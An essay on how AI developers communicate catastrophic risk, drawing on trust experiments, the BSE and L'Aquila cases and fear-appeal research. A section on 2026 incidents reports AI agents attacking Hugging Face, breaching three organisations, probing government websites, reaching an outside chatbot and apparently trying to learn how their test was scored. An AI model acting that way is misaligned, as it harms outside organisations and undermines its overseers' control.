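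People who accept the test can still disagree about the evidence. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that we can't be confident of surviving calls for urgent precautions. That is a lower standard than a 1% chance of catastrophe, because people might build such a technology and survive. A counter-argument in *the basic argument for ai safety* is that, before considering the evidence, the chance of developing superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1%, and that current language models provide little evidence for raising that estimate. Asking for evidence is fair, but the claim about language models is harder to defend now that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code.

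### Experiments on stating uncertainty

Experts and officials often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In one, participants read an official estimate of British unemployment, India's tiger population or the rise in global temperature. Some saw only the estimate, while others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000 unemployed, or the statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

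The researchers measured effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.55. A range lowered trust in the source by 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, and a verbal caveat lowered it by 0.21. In a further test with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, a range made an unemployment figure seem less certain but did not measurably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result for ranges in a survey of 10,519 people about COVID-19 statistics.

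These results give AI developers some reason to prefer a range to a vague caveat. But the experiments used measurable facts about the past or present, mostly from official statisticians, who, unlike developers, have no product to sell. A range for the probability of extinction is also itself a guess, unlike a survey's margin of error, which statisticians can calculate. One experiment found that halving or doubling the width of a range barely affected how uncertain people thought the number was. If this holds for AI, people may think "1% to 50%" is only slightly more uncertain than "5% to 15%".

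Older studies of environmental health risks are closer in subject to AI risk. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that 25% to 49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% saw it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. An AI developer with a reputation for marketing might seem less honest and competent than a government agency when it gives a range, though nobody appears to have tested this.

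Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, looked at what happens when a confident message turns out to be wrong. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine an official announcing a COVID-19 vaccine. Half read that it was "60% effective", and half read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and why the official could not be more precise. Both groups then learned that better research put the figure nearer 40%.

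The two groups trusted the official equally at first, so admitting uncertainty had not reduced trust. After the correction, trust and intention to get vaccinated fell more among those who had read the confident message, with an effect of 0.34 for each. The range may not explain the whole difference, because the official also promised a "very good chance" that the vaccine would work in the confident message, but only "a chance" in the other. Participants were also responding to an imaginary announcement rather than deciding whether to have a real injection.

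The study applies fairly well to claims about AI that later events can contradict. A developer that said its safeguards stop all attacks will probably lose more trust after a break-in than one that gave a range and described its tests. The study applies poorly to estimates of the probability of extinction, because another year of survival is compatible with almost any estimate.

The most recent of these experiments concerns AI, though a much smaller danger than catastrophe. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about using chatbots for health information on 500 American adults, with preregistered hypotheses. A comparison group saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes". Four other groups read cards that described specific risks with examples. The cards covered either general or health-specific risks, with or without an explanation of how chatbots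 produce their answers.

The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, an effect of 0.45. Health-specific cards lowered it by a further 0.26 compared with general ones, while the extra explanations had no clear effect. Overall, participants' confidence about when to rely on a chatbot was slightly lower than in the comparison group, by 0.14, which could easily be chance. Only those who already understood AI well became more confident. Without the cards, the participants who knew least about AI trusted chatbots most, and the cards reduced their trust the most. The comparison group read no cards, so part of the effect may come from spending several minutes thinking about risks.

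Zhou and colleagues also point out that nobody can reliably estimate how often a chatbot's answers lead to harm, so they recommend showing people where harm is likely to arise. Speakers could do the same for catastrophic risk by describing the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. But the study measured trust in a product people can choose to stop using, so it tells us little about how they would judge a developer's estimate of extinction risk. Many participants concluded that they should be careful and check important information, but few could say what they would check or how. A person who hears "greater than 10%" has even less idea what to do, since giving up chatbots would not noticeably change the risk.

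## How reassurance works and how it fails

A government or company that has a frightening estimate and no useful advice may decide to calm people. This can be the right choice. When it is wrong, it usually fails in the same way: officials expect the public to panic, so they play down the danger, then events contradict them and people lose more trust than later good news can easily restore.

### The expectation of panic

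Sociologists have looked for panic in disasters since the 1950s and have found very little of it. Enrico Quarantelli, a founder of the field, defined panic in 1954 as acute fear in which people lose self-control and flee without regard for others. He thought it occurred only in unusual conditions, when people believed that they might soon be trapped, that they could do nothing except run, and that nobody would help them.

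Eleven people died in a crush outside a rock concert in Cincinnati in 1979. Newspapers described a stampede, but the sociologist Norris Johnson read the police interviews with survivors and found mostly accounts of people trying to help those around them. On 11 September 2001, people in the World Trade Center walked down crowded stairs, many of them helping strangers, and nearly everyone below the floors the aircraft hit got out alive.

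Quarantelli's definition is narrow, so much of what newspapers call panic doesn't count. People who queue to withdraw their savings are usually calm and have a sensible reason, but together they can make a bank fail, so officials are right to worry about that. But people who are warned that AI might kill everyone have nowhere to run and little to hoard. No mass flight followed Jacob Coxon's widely read resignation post in September 2026.

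In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) proposed that elites may fear public panic, cause it, or panic themselves. They drew on many examples, including their own research on the 2001 anthrax letters. They called their argument "evocative, not definitive", which seems fair, since examples can't show how often any of this happens.

Officials can frighten people by confusing them. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the company and the authorities gave contradictory accounts of the radiation. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and about 144,000 people left. Officials can also overreact themselves. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the mayor of New Orleans believed exaggerated reports of violence and ordered police to stop rescuing people and go after looters.

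The risk consultants Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard use "panic panic" to describe the panicky feeling officials get when they wrongly think the public is about to panic. *Fear of Fear* (Sandman and Lanard, 2003) suggests several causes. Officials mistake precautions for hysteria, as they did when people in Hong Kong wore masks on the street during the SARS epidemic. Officials who have called a risk small also take continued public worry as personal criticism. And they expect to be blamed for a warning that proves unnecessary. Sandman and Lanard concede that this expectation is realistic, and even a precaution that worked can look unnecessary.

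Fear of causing panic can be deadly. In a note added in 2005, Sandman and Lanard wrote that some officials and experts knew the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 might be coming but did not warn the public because they feared a panic. Even a disorderly rush away from the beach would have saved lives.

### Why playing down a danger can backfire

Too much reassurance can fail before anything goes wrong. Sandman and Lanard (2004) write in *Crisis Communication I* that people who are unsure how worried to be often become more alarmed when officials seem too soothing. A listener who hears several times that a disaster is very unlikely starts to think about the disaster and why the speaker keeps mentioning it.

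Sandman compares reassurance to a seesaw. If people have mixed feelings about a risk and an official takes the reassuring seat, they move to the alarming one. Sandman (2004), in *How to Reassure Without Over-Reassuring*, therefore advises officials to stress what is alarming and put the good news in a subordinate clause. His example is a health department saying that although it has seen no new cases of West Nile virus in the past month, it is still testing dead birds and recommending long sleeves in the evening. He also tells officials never to call anything "safe", though they may call it safer than something else, and to use "unlikely" and "awful" only together.

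This advice comes from a consultant's experience with clients, and the evidence for its parts varies. The vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues supports the claim that confident messages reduce trust if they prove wrong. The evidence for the seesaw is weaker. If it worked reliably, officials could calm the public by sounding frightened, and so could a cynical developer. Sandman thinks officials are so tempted to reassure that they should aim for the alarming seat to end up near the middle. That may be a sensible correction for a nervous press office, but a speaker who deliberately sounds more worried than the evidence warrants is no longer candid.

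### Why trust falls faster than it rises

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that fights over risk come less from public ignorance than from distrust, which modern democracies readily produce. He asked 103 college students to imagine living near a nuclear power plant and to rate how much each of 45 invented news items would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. Bad news, such as managers covering up an accident, affected trust much more than good news, such as a year without safety problems. The only good news with a large effect was that a board of local citizens had received the legal power to shut the plant down.

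Slovic gave several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. An accident is a distinct event, so people notice it more easily than ongoing safe operation. They also give bad events more weight and find sources of bad news more believable. Once people distrust a plant, they avoid its managers and interpret new events through that distrust, so they rarely learn anything that would change their minds.

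Some of this asymmetry between gaining and losing trust is reasonable. Suppose that half of all agencies are careful and half are careless, and that each year the public catches 2% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones in a serious false reassurance. Someone who knows nothing else about an agency starts out 50% confident that it is careful. After a quiet year, with no falsehood exposed, her confidence should rise only to 55% (0.98 out of 1.78), because 80% of careless agencies also have a quiet year. After one exposed falsehood, it should fall to 9% (0.02 out of 0.22), and the agency would then need twelve quiet years to bring it back to 50%.

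The same arithmetic suggests that an agency could regain trust faster by volunteering an embarrassing failure that nobody else was going to discover. If a fifth of careful agencies would do this, but only a fiftieth of careless ones, a single disclosure would raise her confidence from 9% back to 50%. Slovic's citizens' board probably impressed the students for a similar reason, since managers with something to hide would not want one.

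Later research has qualified the finding that bad news affects trust more than good news does. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's judgements depended on both their existing trust in the industry and whether the news was good or bad. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that those with firm views interpreted events to fit those views. It was mainly people in the middle who gave bad news more weight. Slovic's students also rated imaginary headlines, which is easier than changing one's mind about a real institution. A developer that many people already distrust may therefore lose little from another failure, and a trusted one may survive its first, but undecided people are the most likely to turn away.

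### BSE and the campaign of reassurance

In November 1986, scientists at a British government laboratory identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle. It spread through feed containing the remains of other cattle. Nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef.

Ministers knew from 24 February 1988 that civil servants were concerned about a possible link to human health but did not tell the public, according to Nick Brown, the agriculture minister in a later government, who was speaking in a Commons debate (Hansard, 2001). Brown was describing his political opponents, but he relied on the findings of an independent inquiry.

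The government asked scientists led by the zoologist Richard Southwood for advice. In February 1989 they reported that BSE was most unlikely to have any implications for human health, but that if they were wrong, the implications would be extremely serious. This was a fair statement of what they knew, and it satisfies Sandman's rule about "unlikely" and "awful". Over the next seven years, officials quoted the reassurance far more than the warning.

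The government banned the use of cattle remains in feed for cattle and sheep in 1988, and in November 1989 it banned the riskiest cattle offal from human food. In May 1990, scientists announced that a cat had died of a disease similar to BSE, which suggested that BSE could spread to other species through food. John Gummer, then the agriculture minister, responded by offering his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. The chief medical officer announced that everyone, including children and hospital patients, could eat beef safely. In December 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said on television that there was "no conceivable risk" from the beef then on sale.

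On 20 March 1996, Dorrell told the Commons that scientists had identified a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease in ten people, all unusually young for it, and that the most likely cause was exposure to BSE. The European Union banned British beef exports within a week. The government later slaughtered more than four million cattle, and the disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

The BSE Inquiry (2000) found that the British government had not lied to the public about the risk from mad cow disease. Ministers had believed the risk to humans was remote and had worried mainly about an alarmist overreaction. The inquiry still concluded that "this campaign of reassurance was a mistake", because people felt betrayed when the truth came out and stopped believing what the government said about other risks.

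The campaign to reassure shoppers also weakened the safeguards that were supposed to justify the reassurance. The inquiry found that nobody had properly explained the possible danger to the people who had to carry out the precautions. Slaughterhouse workers were supposed to remove the banned offal from every carcass, and local officials were supposed to check that they did. But a worker who had heard the chief medical officer say that beef was safe had little reason to take care over removing the spinal cord. Unannounced visits in 1995 found widespread failures.

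The ministers needed someone to ask, each time they repeated the Southwood conclusion, whether the evidence was still the same. By 1990 the evidence had changed, and their message had become more confident. A better test of their honesty would not have helped much, because they were sincere.

### The L'Aquila earthquake

From late 2008, hundreds of small earthquakes shook the area around L'Aquila, a medieval city in central Italy. A technician named Giampaolo Giuliani claimed he could predict large earthquakes from radon gas, and his warnings frightened people. Seismologists rejected the method, and the authorities ordered him to stop spreading alarm.

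After a stronger shock on 30 March 2009, Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's civil protection department, called a meeting of the national commission on major risks in L'Aquila. Police who were tapping his phone in another investigation recorded him describing the meeting as a media operation to calm people. The scientists met for about an hour on 31 March. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that an earthquake like the one that destroyed the city in 1703 was unlikely in the short term but that nobody could rule it out.

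The public heard a different message from Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, he said the scientists had told him there was no danger, because the small shocks were releasing energy. When the reporter suggested that people could have a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano. His explanation was wrong, because small earthquakes release far too little energy to prevent a large one.

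A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck L'Aquila at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people. Many families there usually left the house after a strong shock and spent the night in a square or a car. Two noticeable shocks had come a few hours earlier, but relatives of the dead later testified that their families had stayed indoors this time because of what the experts had said.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers with manslaughter. Thousands of researchers abroad protested that Italy was trying scientists for failing to predict an earthquake. In October 2012 the trial judge, Marco Billi, convicted all seven over 29 of the deaths and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had asked for. He wrote that he was punishing them for assessing the risk superficially and giving the public incomplete and contradictory information, not for failing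 to predict the earthquake.

In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts, because their statements at the meeting were consistent with the science of the time and they were not responsible for the broadcast. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction for some of the deaths, where witnesses had shown that his reassurance changed what the victims did. It also cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in November 2015.

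The appeal judges' distinction seems right as a matter of criminal law, but it doesn't settle whether the scientists should have publicly contradicted De Bernardinis during the next six days. They knew the claim about energy was false, or could easily have found out that he had made it. A scientist who gives careful advice in a closed meeting but says nothing while an official misreports it does little to help the public.

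L'Aquila also shows that officials had options besides silence and evacuation. An international panel of seismologists, formed after the disaster, explained that a swarm of small shocks can make a large earthquake hundreds of times more likely than usual while leaving the chance below 1% on any given day. If the daily chance were one in a thousand, a city that evacuated every night would do so for almost three years on average before the earthquake came. Evacuating L'Aquila on 31 March would have been hard to defend. But telling people that a large earthquake was unlikely, that nobody could rule it out, and that it was not foolish to sleep outside would have caused almost no disruption.

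### How companies disclosed the AI incidents of 2026

No AI incident so far has done nearly as much harm as BSE or L'Aquila, but the break-ins of 2026 are the best evidence of how developers behave when events contradict the impression that they have their models under control.

| Incident | When it happened | First public account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
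| Anthropic's models breached three organisations | from April | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents probed US government websites | summer | September, by OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent in training reached an outside chatbot | 20 September | by 25 September, by OpenAI |

In the first case, the victim, Hugging Face, announced the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI reached that conclusion on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and then moved to contain the agents. It could not have concealed what it had not noticed, but the delay is still worrying because, during that week, OpenAI could have assured the public in good faith that its agents were behaving properly, and the assurance would have been false.

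OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and two outside organisations that study AI safety, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings the same day. METR counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 had joined the attack. It thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how their test would be scored. That is some reassurance about the agents' aims, but very little about OpenAI's ability to supervise them. The report came more than six weeks after the attack, but readers could compare the company's account with two others. For most of the BSE epidemic, the British public could not check ministers' statements about beef in this way.

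Critics wanted more than reports. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach in September, according to Axios. OpenAI responded mainly by pausing work. In August it said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September it stopped most work with its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses were larger concessions than an apology, but outsiders could not easily verify them.

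Anthropic disclosed its own breaches two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports the company's explanation that it had misconfigured the tests, the earliest of which took place in April. Breaches can go unnoticed, so the gap of more than three months alone does not show that Anthropic was slow. The explanation is partly reassuring because a company can correct a test's set-up, but it also means that a configuration mistake was enough for the models to break into real organisations. At the end of August, Anthropic said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

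In early September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. Sandman advises organisations to make their first announcement the most discouraging one, because it does less damage to say later that things are better than feared than to say they are worse. Anthropic could have followed this advice in July, without knowing about the fourth incident, by saying that it had not finished looking and might find more.

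One of the models involved was Mythos 5. It shared a system card with Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had rated "very low". The breaches do not refute that rating, because it concerned catastrophe, and a model can break into three organisations without making a catastrophe more likely. But a reader who had taken "very low" as a general promise of good behaviour would have felt misled. Developers could avoid some of this misunderstanding by stating next to each rating which bad outcomes could still happen even if the rating is correct.

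The law did little to speed up any of these disclosures. California's SB 53 gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but it defines most such incidents by death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so a break-in that hurts nobody would usually not count. Officials may also keep the reports confidential. Companies therefore decided largely for themselves what to tell the public.

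### When reassurance is right

Many fears are unfounded, and someone has to say so. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. Health officials correctly insisted that the vaccine was safe, but vaccination of young children in England fell from about 92% to 80% over the next several years, and measles returned. Some parents pointed out that the government had also told them beef was safe. By over-reassuring people about BSE, officials had made it harder for their successors to reassure parents about vaccines.

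Reassurance can also work very well. When Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, Americans were withdrawing their savings so fast that he closed every bank in the country. On 12 March he explained on the radio that examiners were checking the banks before they reopened, and that money would be safer in a reopened bank than under the mattress. Congress had just given the government new powers to supply the reopened banks with cash, so his assurance had practical support. Within two weeks, people had returned more than half of the cash they had hoarded. Sandman and Lanard point out that his line about fearing only "fear itself" referred to fear that paralyses, not fear of the Depression, which he treated as justified.

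False alarms do harm. In 1976 the US government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the strain of evacuation and displacement after the 2011 disaster, far more than radiation is likely to cause there. Sandman and Lanard argue that warning people about a trivial risk is a much smaller offence than failing to warn them about a huge one. This is often true of a single warning, but the harm from repeated false alarms adds up. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes and found that more people died where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An area with a false-alarm rate one standard deviation above average could expect 12% to 29% more deaths from a similar tornado.

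False alarms also use up limited attention. A security team that spends a week on an imaginary AI attack has less time to fix real weaknesses, and the public has other dangers to worry about. If the risk from current models is low, as most of their developers say, an honest message about those models would be calm.

Early information is also often wrong. On 16 July Hugging Face could not have given a full account of who had attacked it, and a guess might have blamed an innocent party or a foreign state. In September, news agencies disagreed about why OpenAI had paused its training. The Press Trust of India, following the company's report, cited the incident of 20 September, while the Associated Press cited the probing of government websites. Waiting for better information is reasonable if somebody uses the time to get it and if the people who might be harmed hear about the problem in the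 meantime. The BSE inquiry criticised officials for restricting information about the disease in the first half of 1987, when other vets and scientists could have helped to find out how far it had spread.

### Conditions for keeping trust

Sandman summarises his rules by telling officials to be as reassuring as they can while remaining "virtually certain" that events won't turn out worse. This rule is too strict for catastrophic AI risk when applied to outcomes. No one can be virtually certain that there will be no catastrophe, so even a developer with excellent evidence that the risk is tiny could never say anything comforting. The rule works better for claims about evidence. For example, a developer can say that its testers tried for three weeks and failed to make a model help with a weapon, because it can be virtually certain that this is true.

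A reassurance should claim no more than the evidence supports. De Bernardinis turned a scientific judgement of probability into a promise that there was no danger. A developer makes the same mistake if it finds that one model is hard to misuse and announces that AI is under control. It could say instead that this model, with its current safeguards, is unlikely to help a novice make a pathogen.

Anyone who reassures the public about a risk should say what would change their assessment, and revisit it when that happens. If British ministers had announced in 1989 that they would reconsider their assurances about BSE if it appeared in another species, they would have had to change their message in 1990, when a cat was found to have the disease. AI developers already write down capability levels that trigger stronger safeguards. They could publish similar triggers for withdrawing a reassurance,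 such as an intrusion into someone else's computers.

People exposed to a risk should hear bad news about it quickly, preferably from the organisation responsible. An affected company needs to know at once so it can repair its systems, even if the public has to wait for details that attackers could exploit. The people who operate the safeguards need the unfavourable evidence too, or they may treat their work as a formality, as happened in some slaughterhouses.

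Someone independent should be able to contradict the message. Phillips and his colleagues concluded that governments earn trust by being open, including about uncertainty, and that advisers' reasoning should be public. If the L'Aquila commission had published its own short statement on 31 March, residents could have compared it with the television interview. The citizens' board in Slovic's study had access to information and could also close the plant. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit have no comparable power, so their assurance would be worth more than the company's own but less than one from a body that could stop a release.

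Finally, the message should leave people free to take a precaution that places little burden on others. North Carolina's state epidemiologist, Jeff Engel, did this in August 2003 when he discussed a rare and deadly virus spread by mosquitoes. He said the state had documented only 12 or 13 human infections since 1964, but he also called fear "appropriate" and told people how to protect themselves. Sandman and Lanard report that the local Wal-Mart sold out of insect repellent.

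## What frightening messages do to those who hear them

People in North Carolina who heard Jeff Engel's warning about a mosquito-borne virus could buy insect repellent the same afternoon, but people who read that AI might kill everyone can't buy any comparable protection. Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly in health campaigns, and much of their disagreement is about what people do when a message scares them without telling them how to protect themselves.

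### Threat and efficacy

A fear appeal describes a threat in order to change what people think or do. According to *Accepting Restrictions and Compliance With Recommended Preventive Behaviors for COVID-19*, it is usually conditional: if you don't follow the recommendation, something very bad will happen. Warnings about AI, such as Evan Hubinger's, often leave out the recommendation.

In 1953, Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high-school students lectures on dental hygiene, some much more frightening than others. A week later, students who had heard the mildest lecture had improved their habits the most, and those who had heard the most frightening one had improved the least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach identified. Anxious listeners may let their attention wander, turn against the speaker, or forget the message and play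 down the threat.

In the 1960s, Howard Leventhal and his colleagues gave Yale students booklets that urged them to get a tetanus injection. The more frightening booklet made students keener on the injection but had little effect on whether they got one. About 28% of the students who also received a campus map and help planning a visit to the health centre got the injection, compared with about 3% of those who received only the warning.

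In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte combined earlier theories in the extended parallel process model. In this model, a person who meets a frightening message first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message. If it frightens her, she judges her efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether she could carry it out. When she thinks her efficacy is high, she tries to control the danger by following the advice. When she thinks it is low, she tries to control her fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is manipulating her.

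Suppose a homeowner learns from a test that radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, is seeping into her house. If she knows that a fan will remove most of it and she can afford one, she will probably have it installed. A tenant with radon in her flat may be just as frightened, but if her landlord does nothing and she can't afford to move, she is more likely to decide that the test was faulty or to stop thinking about it.

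According to the model, a more frightening message helps only while people believe they can do something about the threat. Once they stop believing that, more fear produces more denial. A warning that AI may kill everyone should therefore work badly if it doesn't tell people what they can do.

### Evidence from health campaigns

Melanie Tannenbaum, Dolores Albarracín and their colleagues published the main meta-analysis of fear appeals in 2015. It combined experiments from 127 articles, conducted between 1962 and 2014 on more than 27,000 people, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction, with a Cohen's d of 0.29. This means that a random person who saw the more frightening message would score higher than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the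 time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

Frightening messages worked better when they also told people that the recommended response would help, as Witte's model predicts, and when they asked for something people need to do only once, such as getting vaccinated. But even messages that didn't mention efficacy had a positive effect on average. Albarracín said there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire". This counts against the model's prediction that fear without efficacy is counterproductive, although experimenters can't easily make people feel helpless about something like flossing.

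*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute over whether fear appeals work, in which Gerjo Kok and his colleagues argue that they are effective only in very rare cases. In an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, described in *Misinformation lingers in memory*, pictures of sick children meant to persuade parents to vaccinate instead strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism.

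Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as success. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and, to a lesser extent, intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get vaccinated than people who saw one without the fear appeal.

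### Why AI catastrophe is a different case

A vaccination protects the person who has it even if nobody else gets one, but no individual can protect herself from an AI catastrophe in this way. Suppose a law would reduce the chance that AI kills everyone from 10% to 5%, and one more signature on a petition raises the law's chance of passing by one in ten million. Signing would then reduce the signer's own risk of death by five in a billion, so she has almost no reason to sign if she fears only for herself. But if she cares about strangers, she has a very good reason, because the same reduction applies to eight billion people and her signature saves 40 lives on average.

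For catastrophic AI risk, efficacy has to mean what people can achieve together, including whether companies and governments would respond. The writer of a warning also has to recommend something that works. Doctors agree that the tetanus vaccine prevents tetanus, but there is no such agreement among AI researchers that a pause would prevent a catastrophe. The results are also harder to measure, because researchers can count the signatures an AI warning produces but can't tell whether they made anyone safer, whereas health researchers can eventually count who got vaccinated and who fell ill.

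The health studies are therefore a reason to expect that frightening messages about AI will change some opinions, but they provide much less evidence about whether the messages will lead to anything useful.

### Whether warnings about AI raise concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' charge that extinction warnings distract from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not vary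 between groups.

In the first and third experiments, the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines had no consistent effect on concern about present harms. Readers in the second experiment rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect, but the third and largest experiment did not reproduce this. After reading about extinction, people still considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

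These experiments answer only one version of the critics' worry. Participants could rate every danger as serious, because rating one highly did not limit how they rated the others. Newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited time, so talk of extinction could still crowd out other subjects there.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions, and found little sign that it does. They also surveyed a separate group of 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three published articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, the readers had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that safety testing works. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if the readers' view of AI's effect on society had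 shifted than if it hadn't, and about 37 times more probable for safety testing. These ratios measure how strong the evidence is that opinions changed, and even a small change can produce a large ratio. The results were inconclusive on whether the readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI.

The loss of confidence in testing matters for Witte's model because testing is one of the few remedies people might believe in. A warning that makes the threat seem worse and the remedy weaker would push people towards denial. However, the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, so the second set may simply have invited more sceptical answers. The question about society was worded the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

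People who came to hear about extinction gave much higher estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The speaker talked for about 13 minutes, a moderator raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the survey before and after the event. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if nobody outside the AI companies did much to impede them. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

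The median makes the change look larger than it was. Participants chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers treated each answer as the middle of its range, so the median could only move from one midpoint to another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their answers and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their answers and two lowered them, but ten people are too few to show a pattern.

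The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and half of them already thought the risk was about 50% or higher. There was no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The study shows that a talk can sway interested newcomers, but not how it would affect people who would never have attended.

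How a message describes victims also affects concern. For an honours thesis, a student and her colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about one of several AI risks, including deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons. Some stories followed one victim, and others gave statistics about many. All the stories raised concern, but those about one victim raised it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, even though it was the only one set in an imaginary future.

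The experiment did not include extinction, which would leave no survivors to interview and kill more people than readers can picture. A writer could describe what happens to one imaginary family, but readers might then treat the message as fiction. How vivid an event seems is also a poor guide to how likely it is. The researchers said they were not judging whether increasing concern was good.

Plain arguments for AI risk don't always produce clear results. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Katja Grace (2024) describes an informal survey in which she and a colleague showed Americans various arguments of this kind. She calls the results very confusing.

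### Support for regulation and a pause

Johanna Roniger compared fearful and hopeful messages in an experiment on 1,200 Americans for her master's dissertation at Oxford. Participants read one of three articles, except for a control group that read none. All three articles explained that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One dealt only with the risks, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

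The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group, and they were a third as likely as the control group to call it "extremely low". But readers also found the article less credible than the others, which offset part of its effect.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The hopeful article raised support slightly more than the others, though the difference could have been chance. Its readers were more inclined to think regulation would work, as Witte's model predicts. The frightening article did the most to raise support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Both the frightening and hopeful articles made people somewhat more likely to say they would look for more information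 or talk to someone about the risks.

Roniger's study is the closest anyone has come to testing Witte's model on AI catastrophe, but it is a weak test. She wrote only one article for each emotion, so the articles may have differed in other ways, as she acknowledges. She asked people how they felt and whether they thought regulation would work, but did not vary the two independently. People who already liked regulation may have been more likely to say that it works. She also wrote that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes it more likely that some of her results are due to chance.

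A single article can also shift support for regulation without any special attention to emotion. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants more public outreach about AI risk, 56% of participants became moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation after reading a three-minute article about superintelligence.

People may also support rules without believing in a catastrophe. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants in the first round supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing, compulsory incident reports and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Conservatives were more receptive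 to specific measures like these than to "more regulation" in general.

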